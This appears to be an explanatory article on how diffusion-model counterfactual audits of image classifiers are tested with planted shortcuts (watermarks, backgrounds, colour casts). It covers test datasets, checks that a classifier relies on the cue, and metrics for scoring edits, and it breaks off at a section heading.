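# Testing diffusion counterfactual audits on image classifiers with planted shortcuts

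## What is a diffusion counterfactual audit, and why test it on a planted shortcut?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "car". Most are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights in the network until its answers match the labels on a large collection of pictures. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, even the people who built the network may not know which features of a picture it relies on.

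In a diffusion counterfactual audit, the auditor uses an image-generating diffusion model to alter a picture until the classifier gives it a different label, then looks at what changed. Suppose the label goes from "not smiling" to "smiling". The classifier is probably doing its job if the mouth has changed, but something is wrong if the mouth is the same and a mark in the corner has changed. To check whether such audits work, researchers train classifiers on pictures in which they have planted a misleading cue, and see whether the edits reveal it.

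### Shortcuts and the Clever Hans effect

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those in the real world. In work on image classifiers, the word usually means the feature such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

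*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case of a classifier using a shortcut to recognize horses. It compared a deep neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. Heatmaps of the network's decisions highlighted the horse and rider, but those of the older model highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. The photographs came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often bore a copyright watermark. Removing the tag markedly lowered the older model's "horse" score but hardly changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the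 older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. Hans was responding to the questioners' facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see a face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Test accuracy gives little protection against shortcuts, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same accidental pattern. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of on the lungs. Such a model can seem accurate until it is tested on X-rays from another hospital.

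### Counterfactual images, adversarial examples and saliency maps

Explaining a decision with a counterfactual owes much to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on automated decisions and European data protection law. The paper defines an ideal explanation as the closest possible world in which the decision is different. For a rejected loan applicant, that might be the smallest rise in income that would have led to approval.

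For images, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $\tilde{x}$ is the edited one. The score $f$ is positive for the original label, so a negative score means that the label has flipped. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two pictures are, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images, those that could plausibly have come from the dataset. The goal is to find the smallest change that flips the label while keeping the picture realistic.

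Without the realism condition, the search tends to return an adversarial example, which is the original picture plus a faint noise pattern that flips the label. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that a user learns nothing from such a pattern, since the change is invisible. It shows that the network is fragile but doesn't identify any feature. The realism condition forces the search to change something that varies among real pictures, such as a mouth, a hair colour or a tag. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because classifiers also have local quirks within the set of realistic images, and a search for the smallest change can land on one of them.

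The smallest change that flips the classifier's decision can also mislead. If a face is already on the border between smiling and serious, that change may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixel edits. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues prefer one clear change to the mouth, even if the result is further from the original image.

A saliency map marks the pixels or regions that a method credits with the decision, without changing the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind the horse heatmaps, divides the classifier's output score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. The map shows where the evidence lies, but not which property of that region matters. If it highlights a patch on a cheek, the classifier could be relying on the patch's colour or its shape. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) add in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers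 through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution methods, which include saliency maps, can miss a classifier's sensitivity to rescaling or to the overall colour profile, and that they cannot highlight a feature that is absent. An edited picture can, in principle, show all of these.

That argument is about what counterfactuals could do, and the horse case shows that a heatmap is sometimes enough. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2023) gives an example in which a saliency map and an ordinary counterfactual both cover the shortcut without clearly singling it out, so an expert still has to inspect whichever one is used.

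### How a diffusion model edits a picture

A diffusion model is an image generator that works by removing noise. Its training uses a fixed recipe for spoiling pictures:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. The picture is slightly grainy at early steps and only noise by the last. A neural network learns to reverse this process. It takes a noisy picture and the step number and outputs a slightly cleaner picture. Repeating this many times, starting from pure noise, produces a new picture that resembles the training data.

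An auditor wants to keep most of the original, and so starts partway. The method adds noise up to an intermediate level, which wipes out detail but keeps the layout, and then denoises from there. Left alone, the model would return something like the original with some details reinvented. To turn the result into a counterfactual, the method adds a push from the classifier at every step. The push comes from the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the classifier's score. In the version used by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, the next picture is a random draw

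$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance that the denoiser proposes. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier is confident of the new label and the picture is still close to the original. The denoiser keeps the image realistic while the gradient of $L$ steers it.

In an audit, the features of the new class should come from the classifier rather than the generator. A generator that had learned what a smile is could add one to an image even if the classifier doesn't use the mouth. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a diffusion model that has no access to class labels, with the aim that class features enter only through the classifier being audited.

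Another obstacle is that the classifier learned from clean pictures, so a gradient taken directly on the noisy, half-finished ones is unreliable. Much of the difference between the four main methods is in how they handle this.

**DiME**, the 2022 method of Jeanneret and colleagues, was the first to use diffusion models for this purpose. It adds noise to the picture once, up to step 60 of 200, then removes it step by step. At each step, it runs a complete denoising from the current state and computes the classifier's gradient on the resulting clean picture. These repeated runs make DiME slow. It rescales the gradient and applies it to the noisy picture, because tracing the gradient through the whole denoising chain would need too much memory. Loss terms for perceptual and pixel distance keep the edit close to the original, but no mask confines it to one region. If the label does not flip,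 DiME tries again with stronger guidance from the classifier, up to three settings in total.

**FastDiME**, from Weng and colleagues, also encodes once but replaces each inner run with a one-step guess at the clean picture, which makes it up to 20 times faster. To make the guess, it takes the denoiser's estimate of the noise and solves the noising formula for $x$. The guess is cruder than a full denoising, and Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *FiRe* that it can make the gradients unstable. FastDiME also builds a mask as it runs, and allows changes only where the current guess already differs enough from the original.

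Weng and colleagues built FastDiME largely for a related task, testing whether a diagnostic model relies on a shortcut that somebody already suspects, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. They erase the pacemaker with the help of a classifier that recognises pacemakers, then measure how much the diagnostic model's predictions change. The audits discussed here, by contrast, give the method no hint about what to look for.

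**DVCE**, by Augustin and colleagues, likewise encodes once, at the halfway point of the noising process, and uses a one-step guess. A penalty on the summed pixel differences favours sparse edits. Its distinctive feature is a second classifier, hardened against adversarial examples, whose gradients are less noisy. DVCE uses this classifier's gradient but, if it points more than a fixed angle away from the audited classifier's gradient, brings it back to within that angle. Augustin and colleagues found that without this step, an ordinary classifier produced hardly any visible change. However, according to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), the edit follows mainly the hardened model when the two gradients disagree strongly. It may then show what the hardened model associates with the class, rather than what the audited classifier does.

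**ACE**, the 2023 method of Jeanneret and colleagues, builds on an adversarial attack. At every iteration, it briefly noises and denoises the current picture before passing it to the classifier, using 5 steps out of 50 in the experiments on CelebA (a dataset of celebrity faces). Unlike the other three methods, it therefore encodes the picture afresh each time. This filtering removes the fine noise that an attack would normally exploit, so the attack has to make a visible change instead. ACE then marks the regions that changed most and restores the rest of the original with an inpainting procedure called RePaint. Weng and colleagues object that this last stage doesn't use the classifier, so the label could flip back.

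Newer methods are mostly designed for speed and precision. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses classifier gradients to decide which regions may change. FiRe makes all its edits at a single noise level and runs about three times faster than MaskDiME. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) drops the slow gradient search, and criticises earlier fast methods for edits that are too faint to see or that change hair colour and gender together. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on planted shortcuts, which covers ACE, DiME, FastDiME and their own Smooth Counterfactual Explorer.

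### True and false counterfactuals

Delzer and Bender use a classifier that separates smiling from non-smiling faces to illustrate what an auditor hopes to see. Every training picture has a watermark in the bottom right corner, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. They show two edits that change the classifier's label from "not smiling" to "smiling". The first makes the person smile, so it is a true counterfactual. The second only makes the watermark more opaque. It is a false counterfactual because the person's expression, which defines the class, has not changed.

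The term "false counterfactual" is a little misleading, because finding one can mean the audit succeeded. "False" means that the new label is wrong about the picture, but the edit may still accurately show how the classifier behaves. Not every false counterfactual is evidence of a shortcut, since an adversarial change also flips the label without altering the mouth, yet reveals no cue. A true counterfactual doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because one edit shows only one change that was enough to flip the label, and a model that uses both the mouth and the watermark can produce either kind of counterfactual.

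Telling the two apart takes knowledge of the subject. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the example of ovarian follicles, which experts classify as "growing" based on the presence of granulosa cells. An edit that flips the label by enlarging the follicle without adding these cells is false, but a layperson would probably not object to it.

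### Why the answer has to be planted

Jeanneret and colleagues used ACE on an ordinary smile classifier and noticed that the edits kept raising the cheekbones and reddening the cheeks. They then photographed someone with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier labeled the photo "smiling". This confirmed the finding on a real image, outside the generator. But the audit still can't be scored, because nobody knows how many other shortcuts the classifier had and ACE missed.

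Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that saliency maps and related methods can't be tested directly on natural data, because the spurious cues they should find are by definition unknown. The substitutes for a direct test are weak. Agreement with human judgement is not enough, since a model can reach the same diagnosis as a doctor by relying on a watermark. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) write in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that scores for how well an explanation reproduces the model's output have a similar flaw, because explanations that contradict each other can score about the same. Image quality is also a poor guide, because an ugly edit that shows the shortcut is more useful to an auditor than a good-looking one that hides it.

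Planting a cue gives experimenters a correct answer they would otherwise lack. For example, if they paste a copyright tag into the corner of each face image and correlate it with the label, they know what the shortcut is and which pixels it occupies, and can check each edit against that.

However, planting a shortcut in the data does not guarantee that the model uses it, and an audit is meant to identify what the model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate these into two kinds of ground truth, the features that determine the label in the data and the features the model actually uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) reports a network that reached 100% training accuracy on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, while using only those at the edge. An audit of that network would have been right not to flag the central objects.

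To ensure that an accurate classifier uses the planted cue, Zhou and colleagues weaken the link between the original image content and the label. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new labels. A classifier that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so a model that scores well above 50% on a large test set must be using the cue. They trained 100 bird classifiers this way, 70 of which passed 95% test accuracy, and ran five saliency methods on those 70. None consistently put nearly all its weight on the manipulated region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its weight there when the region covered 40% of the image.

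Training a classifier on random labels allows a clean test, but the classifier is unusual because it has nothing legitimate to learn. Most tests of counterfactual audits keep the original labels and make the cue correlate strongly with them. This is closer to how shortcuts arise in practice, but experimenters must then check separately that the classifier learned the cue.

With a known cue in place, an audit still has to establish whether the edited picture changes the cue, and whether a person who looks at the picture notices the change and draws the right conclusion. A program can answer the first question by comparing images, but the second needs human subjects. The answers can differ. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues observed that ACE often flips the label with pictures that are hard to tell from the originals, and a change nobody can see is of little use to an auditor. On the first question,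 much of the head-to-head comparison of edits comes from one group in Berlin, and on the second, most of the user studies tested counterfactuals made without diffusion.

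## How is a shortcut planted, and how do we know the classifier uses it?

To plant a shortcut, experimenters pick a cue they can control and arrange the training images so that the cue nearly always matches the label. They then have to show that the trained classifier depends on the cue.

### The test sets

In the Waterbirds dataset, a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset's makers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. According to Wang and Lu's *Inference Dynamics* (2026), 95% of each class in the 4,795 training pictures has the matching background, while the validation and test pictures are more balanced. The labels contain a few mistakes. The original script looks for fragments of species names, so it counts the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026).

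Coloured MNIST starts from greyscale handwritten digits. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, gave each digit its own background colour by repainting every fully black pixel. The colour always matches the digit, so the most common pixel value identifies it. Other versions colour the digit itself. Delzer and Bender describe a version where half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white, so a red digit must be a zero, but a white one could be any digit.

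Delzer and Bender's smiling test uses CelebA faces with a watermark that varies only in opacity, from invisible to solid. The opacity is above one half in 98% of the smiling faces and below one half in 98% of the others. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues use a similar copyright tag and keep a mask of the pixels it occupies.

Square is a fully synthetic dataset. Each picture shows a small red square on a plain background. Four numbers, called latent factors, describe each picture: the square's brightness, the background's brightness, and the square's two coordinates. The task is to say whether the square is dark or bright, and the background's brightness is the planted cue.

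Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of healthy tissue and of tissue with breast cancer metastases. Hospitals produce slides with different colour casts, so a shortcut can be planted by selecting images, without pasting anything into them. Delzer and Bender took images from two hospitals, one with pinker slides and one with more purple slides, and selected them so that hospital and diagnosis match in 98% of cases. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues simulate the extreme case, in which all the cancerous samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from the other.

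Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) wrote Two4Two, a program that draws abstract animals made of eight blocks, for studies with human participants. They avoided composite photographs because a dog pasted into a bamboo forest looks artificial and might confuse people. One pair of legs points inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". The program also controls the animal's colour, block shape, posture and background.

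Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, planted two cues in a Two4Two dataset of two animals, Peekies and Stretchies. Leg position runs from 0 to 1, and the two animals are equally likely between 0.48 and 0.52. They made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue only in that range, so colour helps to tell the animals apart when leg position can't. Block shape follows the class only when leg position already identifies it, and so adds no information.

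| Test set | True feature | Planted cue | Size and position of the cue | Match in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird | Land or water | Large, around the bird | 95% |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit shape | Background colour | Large, around the digit | 100% |
| CelebA smiling | Facial expression | Opacity of a tag | Small, in a corner away from the mouth | 98% |
| Square | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background | Large, around the square | 98% |
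| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer | Hospital's colour cast | Whole image, including the cells | 98% or 100% |
| Two4Two | Leg position | Body colour, block shape | On the animal, legs included | Depends on leg position |

The position of the cue affects how easy it is to check an explanation. With the copyright tag, a program can compare the pixels inside the mask before and after an edit. In Camelyon17 and Two4Two, the cue and the true feature occupy the same pixels, so a mask can't separate them. Sixt and colleagues wanted this overlap because overlapping features are hard to tell apart in a saliency map and common in real data.

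### Why reliance needs its own check

A classifier can ignore a cue that predicts the label well, as the network in *AttributionLab* did. Sixt and colleagues note that a feature's importance depends on the network's architecture, the optimisation process and even the random starting weights. The experiment is meant to measure how reliable the audit is, so the evidence for whether a classifier uses the cue has to come from something other than the audit.

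### Accuracy by group

The cheapest check uses ordinary test pictures. Two classes and two states of the cue make four groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Bender, Delzer and colleagues define average group accuracy as the plain mean of the four accuracies:

$$\mathrm{AGA} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}$$

Here each $a$ is the share of correct answers in one group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four.

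Suppose a test set has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, with the same 95% match between bird and background as the training data. It contains 475 waterbirds on water, 25 waterbirds on land, 475 landbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background gets the 950 matched pictures right and the other 50 wrong, so its ordinary accuracy is 95%. Its average group accuracy is (100 + 0 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that guesses at random would also average 50%, but it would score about 50% in every group.

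Delzer and Bender's classifiers come close to this pattern on three sets with a 98% match. The fourth row shows a blond-hair classifier, where the cue is the person's gender.

| Training set | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy (test) | Worst-group accuracy (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| CelebA smiling | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
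| CelebA blond hair | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

The cue matches the class equally strongly in all four sets, but the blond-hair classifier relies on its cue much less. Delzer and Bender attribute this to gender being a complex visual feature, since networks tend to use simple cues over complex ones. They also built a version of Square in which only one class has a skewed background, where the average group accuracy was 68.1%.

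Group accuracy is informative only when measured on enough unseen pictures. The Square classifier scored 100% on every group in its training data because it had memorised the eight pictures in each rare group. The validation data had only two pictures per rare group, and on it the Camelyon17 classifier's average group accuracy was 75%, about 20 points higher than on a test set with 1,700 pictures per group.

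Training on Waterbirds doesn't guarantee that a classifier will rely on the background either. Wang and Lu fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. With standard training, these averaged 96.8% accuracy and 75.8% in the worst group, so they must have been using the bird in most of the mismatched pictures. Part of the gap from Delzer and Bender's results may come from how each team chose its final model. Wang and Lu kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data, which favours models that rely less on the cue. Delzer and Bender kept the one with the best ordinary accuracy. They also started from random weights.

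Group weighting also matters on Waterbirds. Its test set has 2,255 landbirds on water but only 642 waterbirds on land, according to *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026), so a simple average over all the mismatched pictures would mostly measure performance on landbirds.

### What a correlation of 0.96 means

Papers describe the strength of a planted cue in different units. The 95% for Waterbirds is the share of pictures in which cue and class agree. Bender, Delzer and colleagues instead set a "correlation parameter" to 0.96, without a formula in the main text. It is almost certainly a correlation coefficient. If both classes and both cue states are equally common, and cue and class agree in a share $m$ of the pictures, the coefficient is

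$$\rho = m - (1 - m) = 2m - 1$$

A coefficient of 0.96 therefore means a 98% match. Two details support this reading. In their experiments, a parameter of 0 stands for no correlation, which would be a 50% match. Their uncorrected classifiers for Square, smiling, blond hair and Camelyon17 also have the same average group accuracies as the ones Delzer and Bender trained at a 98% match.

Reading 0.96 as a 96% match instead of a correlation coefficient would double the expected number of counterexamples in a training set of 800, from 16 to 32. The same group's experiment with a parameter of 0.6 used an 80% match, which fits the coefficient reading. We can't tell from the symbol $\rho$ which is meant, since *Peel, Don't Whack* writes $\rho = 0.95$ for the background in its version of Waterbirds, apparently meaning the usual 95% match. For balanced classes, that would be a coefficient of 0.90.

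### Swapping only the cue

A classifier that relies on the cue would have poor accuracy in the rare groups, but those pictures might be difficult for some other reason. A more direct check is to change only the cue in a picture.

Wang and Lu did this for a study of how a cue's influence spreads through the layers of a network. Before tracing a cue, they had to confirm that it affected the prediction. For Waterbirds they built a second picture

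$$x' = A \odot F + (1 - A) \odot B'$$

where $F$ is the bird and $A$ is a mask that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $B'$ is a new background of the opposite type. The bird keeps its pixels, size and place. They then measured

$$\Delta = z_c(x) - z_c(x')$$

where $c$ is the class predicted for the original picture and $z_c$ is the classifier's raw score for that class, before conversion to a probability. They kept only pictures with a drop of at least 0.5. If the other class's score stays the same, a drop of that size cuts the odds of the original answer by about 40%. The label doesn't have to change, so this check picks up partial reliance. It also works picture by picture, which would suit a test of audits, because a classifier may depend on the background in one photograph and on the bird in the next.

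But a new background changes colours, textures and lighting as well as replacing land with water. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares swaps to the opposite type of background with swaps to another scene of the same type, using 23,176 pasted bird pictures and models that link images to text, with no further training. For three of the models, opposite-type swaps moved the scores only 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as same-type swaps. According to the paper, scene variation and traces of the pasting also limit any causal reading. A drop in score after a single background swap is therefore weak evidence that the type of background caused it.

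*Peel, Don't Whack* also plants a background and a watermark together and can change either one. It applies harmless edits, such as mirroring the picture or slightly altering its colours, to measure how much the classifier reacts to any change at all. In the reverse test, it replaces the bird with one of the other class and keeps the background and watermark. The classifier should then change its answer if it relies on the bird, but not if it relies on the cues.

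In coloured MNIST, the swap recolours the background. When Hinns and Martens gave each background the colour of the next digit's class, the predictions changed with the colour. Their results table gives the background a frequency of 100% for all ten digits, but the background was the only part their method could edit in this set, so no other feature could have appeared.

### Varying one factor at a time

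When a program draws the pictures, experimenters can redraw one with a single property changed. Delzer and Bender did this for Square, generating pictures across a grid of square and background brightnesses and plotting the classifier's predictions. The boundary between the two predicted classes ran almost parallel to the square-brightness axis, so the feature the classifier was supposed to use had little effect on its predictions.

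Sixt and colleagues applied the same idea to a Two4Two classifier with 96.7% test accuracy. For each property, they recorded how often changing it flipped the prediction and how far the raw score typically moved. They also fitted a straight line relating the change in the property to the change in the score. The line's $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the score that the line explains, and it is near 0 if the score moves in no consistent direction.

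| Property changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (true feature) | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Body colour (planted) | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape (planted) | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending (unbiased) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation (unbiased) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background colour (unbiased) | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

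The classifier clearly uses leg position, and it uses colour to a lesser degree. It is harder to tell whether it uses block shape, because changing the shape flips hardly more predictions than bending does and typically moves the score less. Only the $R^2$ separates the two, because changes in shape push the score in a fairly consistent direction and bending does not. A few flips also prove little, since this classifier changes its answer 2.6% of the time when only the background colour changes, even though that colour was always unrelated to the class.

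### Control models

The checks so far establish that a classifier uses the cue. Auditing that classifier shows how often the audit finds a real shortcut. Measuring how often it reports a shortcut that isn't there requires a control model, which has the same task and architecture but is trained on pictures in which cue and class are unrelated. The same checks must show that the control does not use the cue, because a network could remain sensitive to a watermark even when the watermark predicts nothing.

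Suppose an audit alters the watermark in 80% of its edits on the biased classifier. This is strong evidence if the control classifier's figure is 5%, but almost none if it is 75%. A figure as high as 75% is quite possible with diffusion models. Delzer and Bender trained their image generator on the same skewed pictures as the classifier. If smiles appear almost exclusively beside bold watermarks in those pictures, the generator might strengthen the mark whenever it adds a smile, whichever classifier is guiding it.

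Delzer and Bender trained a suitable candidate, an oracle that learned the task from data with four equal groups, but they used it to judge edits rather than auditing it as a classifier. The Camelyon17 oracle of Bender, Herrmann and colleagues is unsuitable because they trained it to recognise the hospital as well as the cancer. Bender, Delzer and colleagues come nearer to a controlled comparison by showing edits for the same classifier before and after retraining. In their smiling examples, the edits change the tag before retraining and the expression afterwards. These examples are encouraging, but a selection of pictures isn't enough to measure a false alarm rate.

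### What planted cues leave out

Most planted cues are simple, and experimenters usually plant one at a time. In the CelebA set with the watermark, a single number describes the cue. Gender in the blond-hair set involves several features, such as beard, hairstyle, chin and make-up, and none is decisive alone. An edit could change one of them and leave an observer unsure what the classifier responds to.

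Real pictures can also contain several shortcuts at once. UrbanCars, which Wang and Lu use alongside Waterbirds, imitates this by giving each car a background and a nearby object that independently match its class 95% of the time, so both match in about 90% of the training pictures. Classifiers with standard training averaged 94.7% accuracy on this set but 47.7% in the worst group. An audit that exposed only the background would have found one of the two planted shortcuts.

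Natural cues may be weaker than planted ones and harder to separate from the true feature. The ovarian follicle images, which Delzer and Bender also test, contain a natural correlation between follicle size and growth stage. The two agree in 82% of the 1,507 images, well below the match in most planted sets. Follicles get larger as they develop, whereas a copyright tag has no such connection to a smile. An edit that adds granulosa cells (the true feature) and enlarges the follicle could therefore reflect the classifier's shortcut or just ordinary biology.

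## How is it decided whether a counterfactual has revealed the shortcut?

Papers on counterfactual images usually score them on whether they change the classifier's prediction, look real and stay close to the original. An edit can do well on all three and still reveal nothing about the planted cue. Experimenters who planted the cue can also check whether the edit changed it, and whether the prediction changed because of something the classifier relies on.

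### What the usual scores miss

The flip rate is the share of attempted images for which the edit changes the label:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Most papers measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of edited pictures with those of a set of real ones. Lower values are better. Jeanneret and colleagues measured closeness in two ways when they tested DiME on faces. Face verification accuracy is the share of edits that a face-recognition network still matches to the original person. The mean number of attributes changed is the average number of CelebA's 40 labels, such as "blond hair" or "eyeglasses", that differ after the edit.

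Faint noise that flips the label can score well on all of these. An edit that adds a smile and leaves the watermark unchanged can also score well, even if the classifier relies on the watermark in most pictures.

The scores also depend on one another. Researchers usually compute realism and closeness on successful edits only, so a method that fails on hard images can score better on those measures. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiVE, which uses an older type of image generator, and reported no flip rate for it. When Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed DiVE's edits on a smile classifier, only 44.6% flipped the label. A longer search raised the flip rate to 92.0%, but face verification accuracy fell from 97.3% to 73.4% and the FID worsened from 29.4 to 36.8.

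### Measuring the change in the cue

For a cue with a known mask, such as the copyright tag, one simple measure is the share of all pixel change that falls on the tag:

$$s = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,|x_p - \tilde{x}_p|}{\sum_p |x_p - \tilde{x}_p|}$$

Here $p$ runs over the pixels, and the mask $m_p$ is 1 on the tag and 0 elsewhere. If pixel values change by 100 units in total and 70 of those fall on the tag, $s$ is 0.7, which is high for a mark in one corner. But $s$ ignores the direction of the change, so an edit that makes the tag bolder can get the same score as one that scrambles it.

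Other cues must be measured by a number that describes the cue itself. In Square, a program can measure the background's brightness directly from the image. For photographs and tissue images, the numbers must come from an oracle. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues describe each face by the 40 outputs of a network trained on CelebA's attributes, and each Camelyon17 image by an oracle's scores for tissue type and hospital.

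An invented example shows how the measures behave. Suppose a Square classifier relies mostly on the background. An auditor takes five pictures of a bright square on a bright background (both 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and tries to edit each one so that the classifier labels it "dark". One attempt fails. For the other four, the table lists how far the edit moved the latent factors and whether it also flipped the label given by a second network trained to copy the classifier.

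| Edit | Square darker by | Background darker by | Sideways shift | Vertical shift | Copy also flips | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.98 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.98 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.50 |
| D | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | No | 0.98 |

If a background below 0.5 counts as dark, half of the successful edits (A and C) changed the cue. A, C and D are all false counterfactuals because the square is still bright, but D is an adversarial change that nobody could see.

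### The non-adversarial rate

To filter out edits like D, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues distil the classifier, which means training a second network to reproduce the first one's answers. The second network starts from different random weights, so it is unlikely to share the first one's quirks. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful edits that flip both:

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

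In the example, this is 3 out of 4. Multiplying it by the flip rate cancels the number of successful edits:

$$\mathrm{FR} \times \mathrm{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{flipped both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped both}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempted images with a robust flip, here 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a follow-up from the same group, reports this share directly. Either rate alone can mislead. On Square, for instance, ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate but flipped only 3.4% of the images.

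A robust flip need not involve the cue. The copy learns all of the classifier's behaviour, including the shortcut, so its prediction can flip when edit A changes the background as well as when edit B changes the square.

Some adversarial patterns also carry over from one network to another. The follow-up paper warns that such a pattern can fool the classifier, its copy and the oracle together, and so score well on every measure that uses them. It cites the group's own earlier method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. That method's edits to faces often added masks and textures that don't look like parts of a real face, yet they had a high non-adversarial rate. The method may also have an advantage in this test because it searches for edits using a smoothed, distilled copy of the classifier. The paper now calls the measures "necessary but not sufficient" and gives more weight to how much the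 classifier improves after retraining on the edits.

### Comparing the classifier with an oracle

Some papers call a second model an "oracle" even though it wasn't specially protected from the shortcut. For networks that predict a number instead of a class, *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) trains a second network with the same architecture and measures how much the two networks' predictions differ on the edited pictures. A small difference suggests that the edit doesn't exploit one network's quirks. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained models give to the new class.

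The meaning of such a score depends on the second model's training data. Suppose an edit makes the watermark bolder and the classifier now assigns a 95% probability to a smile. If the second model learned the same shortcut, it may also assign 95%, and the product of the two probabilities is about 0.90. If it learned to recognise smiles from data without the shortcut, it may assign 5%, and the product is about 0.05. That low score would be evidence of the shortcut, but under this measure it counts as a sign of a bad counterfactual.

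In their benchmark, Rodríguez and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the classifier changes its label while the oracle still predicts the original class. This criterion counts false counterfactuals automatically, but it also counts adversarial changes.

It also assumes that the oracle labels edited pictures much as a person would. Rodríguez and colleagues asked 20 people whether the attribute in question was present in edited faces, and compared their answers with the oracle's. The correlation was statistically significant for all five methods, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. Half of the starting photographs were ones where the oracle's prediction was uncertain, which probably lowered the agreement, but these correlations are still weak for a model that stands in for human judgement.

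### The dominant rate

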